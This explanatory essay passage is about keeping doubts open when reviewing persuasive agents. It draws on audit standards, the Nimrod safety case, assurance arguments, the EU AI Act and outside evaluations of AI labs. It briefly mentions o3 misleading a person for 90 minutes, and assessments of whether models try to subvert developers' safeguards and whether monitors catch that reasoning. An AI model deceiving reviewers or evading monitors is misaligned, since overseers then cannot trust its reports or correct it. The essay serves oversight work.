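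The log should include who produced each piece of evidence and who chose the test, so that readers can see how weak a favourable review from an unidentifiable account is. The final entry lets the organisation go ahead with a doubt still open, provided a named person accepts it. SEC examiners closed their examinations of Madoff with many questions unresolved, and the investors he reassured had no way of knowing this.

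The record could also carry an AI reviewer's objection over into a fresh conversation.

None of the experiments described so far tested a record like this, and people could fill it in carelessly. Its best support is that auditors and safety engineers, who have long dealt with persuasive insiders, use similar rules.

### What auditors do with a good answer

Financial auditors depend on answers from managers who know the company far better than they do and who sometimes want to mislead them. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards that auditors follow in many countries. Its new standard on fraud, IAASB's *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), covers financial periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so nobody can yet tell whether it changes what auditors do. It contains several rules for pursuing a suspicion:

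- Auditors must investigate when people in the company give inconsistent answers.
- If a document may not be genuine, they must look further, for example by contacting the third party it supposedly came from.
- They must treat an allegation of fraud as suspected fraud once they learn of it.
- They must not design their tests to favour evidence that supports what managers claim.
- They must record any suspected fraud, the results of their work, their main judgements and their conclusion.

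The standard also keeps managers from settling doubts about themselves. Auditors who suspect managers of fraud must tell the company's board and discuss with it what further work the audit needs. If they can't get enough evidence to decide whether fraud has materially distorted the accounts, they must work out how that affects their published opinion. So they can't simply go back to believing the managers, and they may be unable to give a clean opinion.

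The rule on inconsistencies would not cover a plausible and consistent answer, but other standards do. ISA 520, an international standard on analysing a company's figures, requires auditors who find a significant unexpected difference to ask managers about it and obtain evidence for the answer. The US standard AS 2810 requires auditors to corroborate managers' explanations of significant unusual items. They must do further work if an explanation seems implausible, inconsistent with other evidence, imprecise or short of useful detail. Under rules like these, the reviewer would have to check the agent's paragraph about the clock function before accepting it.

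IAASB's *Professional Skepticism in Going Concern & Fraud* (2025) adds that when auditors assess whether a company can stay in business, they must consider whether managers' judgements, taken together, suggest bias, even if each is reasonable by itself. The person whom o3 misled for 90 minutes did not consider its answers together in this way.

Employers can undermine such rules by penalising people who follow them. In 2016 the accounting researcher Joseph Brazel and colleagues reported experiments in which auditors evaluated a subordinate who had investigated something further for good reason. The evaluators gave lower ratings when the extra work found no misstatement than when it found one, although the decision to investigate was equally sound. An auditor who expects this treatment will learn to investigate only when almost sure of finding something. A doubt record might help, because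 a supervisor could judge the reason for the doubt as it stood before anyone knew the result.

### Safety cases and the Nimrod

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Engineers write them for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. But a team that sets out to show that a system is safe may collect only the evidence in favour.

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in the *Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably reached a hot-air duct. He thought the aircraft's recent safety case had been the best opportunity to find this design flaw. But the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for some 30 years.

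Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems, the company that prepared the Nimrod's safety case, had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. It presented the work as finished without telling its customer, the Ministry of Defence, how much remained. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without having read the reports. The engineers had a list of unresolved doubts, but it didn't protect anyone because the people approving the case relied on the reassuring conclusion. A record of doubts could fail the same way if the approver saw only the word "closed".

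*Eliminative argumentation* is meant to prevent this by having engineers build an argument by listing possible defeaters, or reasons for doubt, and trying to eliminate each one. Suppose the claim is that sessions on the patched shop end on time. A customer in another time zone who stays logged in past the limit would count against the claim itself. Finding that someone had tested an old version of the code would undermine the evidence, and testing in only one browser would weaken the step from the evidence to the claim.

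*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score for such arguments, written x|y, where x is the number of defeaters resolved and y is the total number in the argument. An argument with seven of its ten defeaters resolved scores 7|10. The score isn't a probability, and resolving another defeater raises confidence by no defined amount. A careless team can also get a full score, such as 3|3, by listing only three easy doubts and resolving them.

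Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's framework, described in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), keeps the defeaters and their treatment in the safety case, where a later reader can find them. Engineers argue for the claim, look for defeaters, and then consider any doubts that remain. For example, the doubt about time zones could end in one of three ways:

- The team refutes it by testing a customer in another time zone whose session ends on time. Others can then challenge that test.
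- The test confirms it, and the team corrects the code or makes a more modest claim.
- The team can't settle it at a reasonable cost and accepts it as a *residual doubt*, giving a reason, such as that the shop has very few customers abroad.

### Safety cases for AI

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to an argument that an AI system cannot help with serious cyberattacks. It recommends bringing in outside challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

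They also tried to calculate how confident a decision-maker should be in the conclusion. If an argument has n parts that must all hold, and each has probability p of being right, there are two simple ways to combine them:

product method: confidence = pⁿ

sum of doubts: confidence = 1 − n(1 − p)

The product method assumes that the parts are independent, while the sum of doubts gives a minimum for overall confidence even if they aren't. For a small, seven-part fragment of the safety case, both methods require about 99.3% confidence in each part to reach 95% overall. By the same arithmetic, an argument with 100 parts would need about 99.95% confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can reach such levels when the parts include judgements about the future, although several different arguments for the same claim might make it easier.

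They used language models instead of a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but not necessarily accurate, since models often make the same mistakes. Their advice on which defeaters to tackle first seems more useful. They advise developers to consider how much a defeater would damage the argument, how likely it is to prove correct, and how much effort it would take to resolve.

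In 2026 OpenAI said that new outside assessments of its models would complement its own safety cases. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that one assessor, Apollo Research, will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' safeguards, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A list of defeaters would show how these claims depend on each other. If monitors couldn't detect the reasoning, a clean record of internal use would be much weaker evidence that no model had tried to subvert safeguards.

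### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable overseers to disregard or reverse a system's output when necessary, and to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much.

The investment experiments suggested that awareness does little to stop people dropping doubts, and the invoice reviewer was already wary enough to ask a question. Article 14 protects an overseer's power to act on a doubt but mostly leaves open what evidence should settle it. It is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where at least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it. Some police, border and asylum uses are exempt.

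These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, but National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI systems embedded in other products, they start on 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report (2026). It adds that the delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to publish detailed standards. Those standards could make the duties more specific, for example by having overseers record why they dropped an objection.

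### Who may close a doubt about a leading AI model?

Outsiders who doubt that a company's newest model is safe can't easily investigate, because the company holds most of the evidence. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let some outside evaluators see more of it.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

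In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the purpose was to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and to list the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

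Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't judge whether they would have reached METR's conclusions. They also can't assume the worst about the missing parts, as the wary buyer in Milgrom's persuasion games would, because a company has a reason to hide even reassuring evidence from its competitors.

METR kept some disagreement on the public record. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. When METR revised its review of an earlier Anthropic report, it published both versions with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see which of its views had changed (METR, 2026).

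On 16 November, OpenAI announced similar but more limited arrangements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares the terms for three assessments.

| | METR at Anthropic, November report | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Extensive non-public data | Six people for four months, within agreed limits | Six weeks, and OpenAI decides on further requests |
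| **What the company may redact or ask to redact** | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| **What the evaluator may disclose** | Whether findings depended heavily on redacted information | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

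These terms allow evaluators to keep a doubt open in public, but the companies control much of the evidence that could settle it. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps rumours out of the report, but it may also keep out an employee's warning. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the pilot.

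According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about such models. They will give an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes to the committee. The committee could therefore keep a doubt open when the team responsible for the model would prefer to close it, though the public might never learn of the doubt.

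Critics find the OpenAI terms too weak. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but welcomes it because nobody forced OpenAI to run it. OpenAI and Anthropic had previously sought control over what evaluators published, according to a Reuters report described in Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026).

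An evaluator paid by the company it evaluates may be less independent, which is a good reason not to let its approval alone close a doubt. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, apart from computing costs, equipment and workspace. Companies pay their financial auditors too, so payment doesn't make an evaluation worthless.

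### When is it reasonable to stop checking?

Rules like these could paralyse an organisation, since somebody can always think of another doubt. One answer is to apply the earlier cost rule and stop when another check would cost more than the loss it would probably prevent.

Suppose a patch has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a wrong patch would waste 200 hours of work. The expected loss is 5% × 200, or 10 hours, so a four-hour check is worthwhile. The break-even point is 4 ÷ 200, or 2%, and the team can reasonably stop checking once the chance of error falls below that.

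| Evidence so far | Chance of error | Expected loss | Make a four-hour check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 5% | 10 hours | Yes |
| **A plausible explanation** | 4.2% | 8.5 hours | Yes |
| **A pass on a test that catches 95% of errors** | 0.3% | About half an hour | No |

The second row uses the likelihood ratio of 1.19 from the earlier worked example. An explanation would need a ratio of about 2.6 to lower the doubt to 2% without a test. The last row assumes that correct patches always pass.

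Whether another check is worthwhile also depends on how many errors it would catch. If the team's first test catches only half of all errors, a pass leaves a 2.6% chance of error and an expected loss of about five hours. A second test that catches nearly every error would be worth four hours, but repeating the first would not, even if the two results were independent.

When no practical check exists, the team has to either reject the patch or accept a residual doubt, and should compare the expected loss with the benefit of going ahead. The threshold is least useful for possible catastrophes, because nobody can estimate their probability or the loss with much confidence. Multiplying a tiny guessed probability by an enormous guessed loss can justify almost any amount of checking. Barrett and colleagues found credible numbers very hard to get even for their small fragment, though they thought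 trying to estimate them improved the argument.

### False alarms

Too many doubts can be as harmful as too few. Hospital monitors sound so often that staff may silence, ignore or stop noticing them, which is called *alarm fatigue*. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, cited an estimate that 85% to 99% of alarm signals required no clinical action. It had also received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents over three and a half years, 80 of which were fatal.

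An AI reviewer could easily create the same problem. Suppose it examines 1,000 patches, 50 of them wrong, and raises a doubt about 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. It will flag 40 wrong patches and 190 right ones, so about five in six of its doubts will be false alarms. If a wrong patch wastes 200 hours, each flag still represents an expected loss of about 35 hours, which justifies a four-hour check. But a person who has investigated a dozen false alarms may start closing flags without reading them, and dismissing half of the flags at random would let through about 20 wrong patches that the reviewer had caught.

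If a wrong patch would waste only 20 hours, the expected loss per flag is about 3.5 hours, so a four-hour check is no longer worthwhile. A team could therefore rank its open doubts by chance of error times loss, and accept the outputs with small expected losses, adding a note to each. This should also make the remaining flags easier to take seriously.

Teams can also use old doubt records to learn which kinds of doubt are worth raising. If 150 checks of one kind have found no errors, the rule of three puts the chance of error below about 2%. That is the break-even point in the 200-hour example, so the team could stop making that check. It should resume the check when the agent or the code changes, because the new cases may not resemble the ones already checked.
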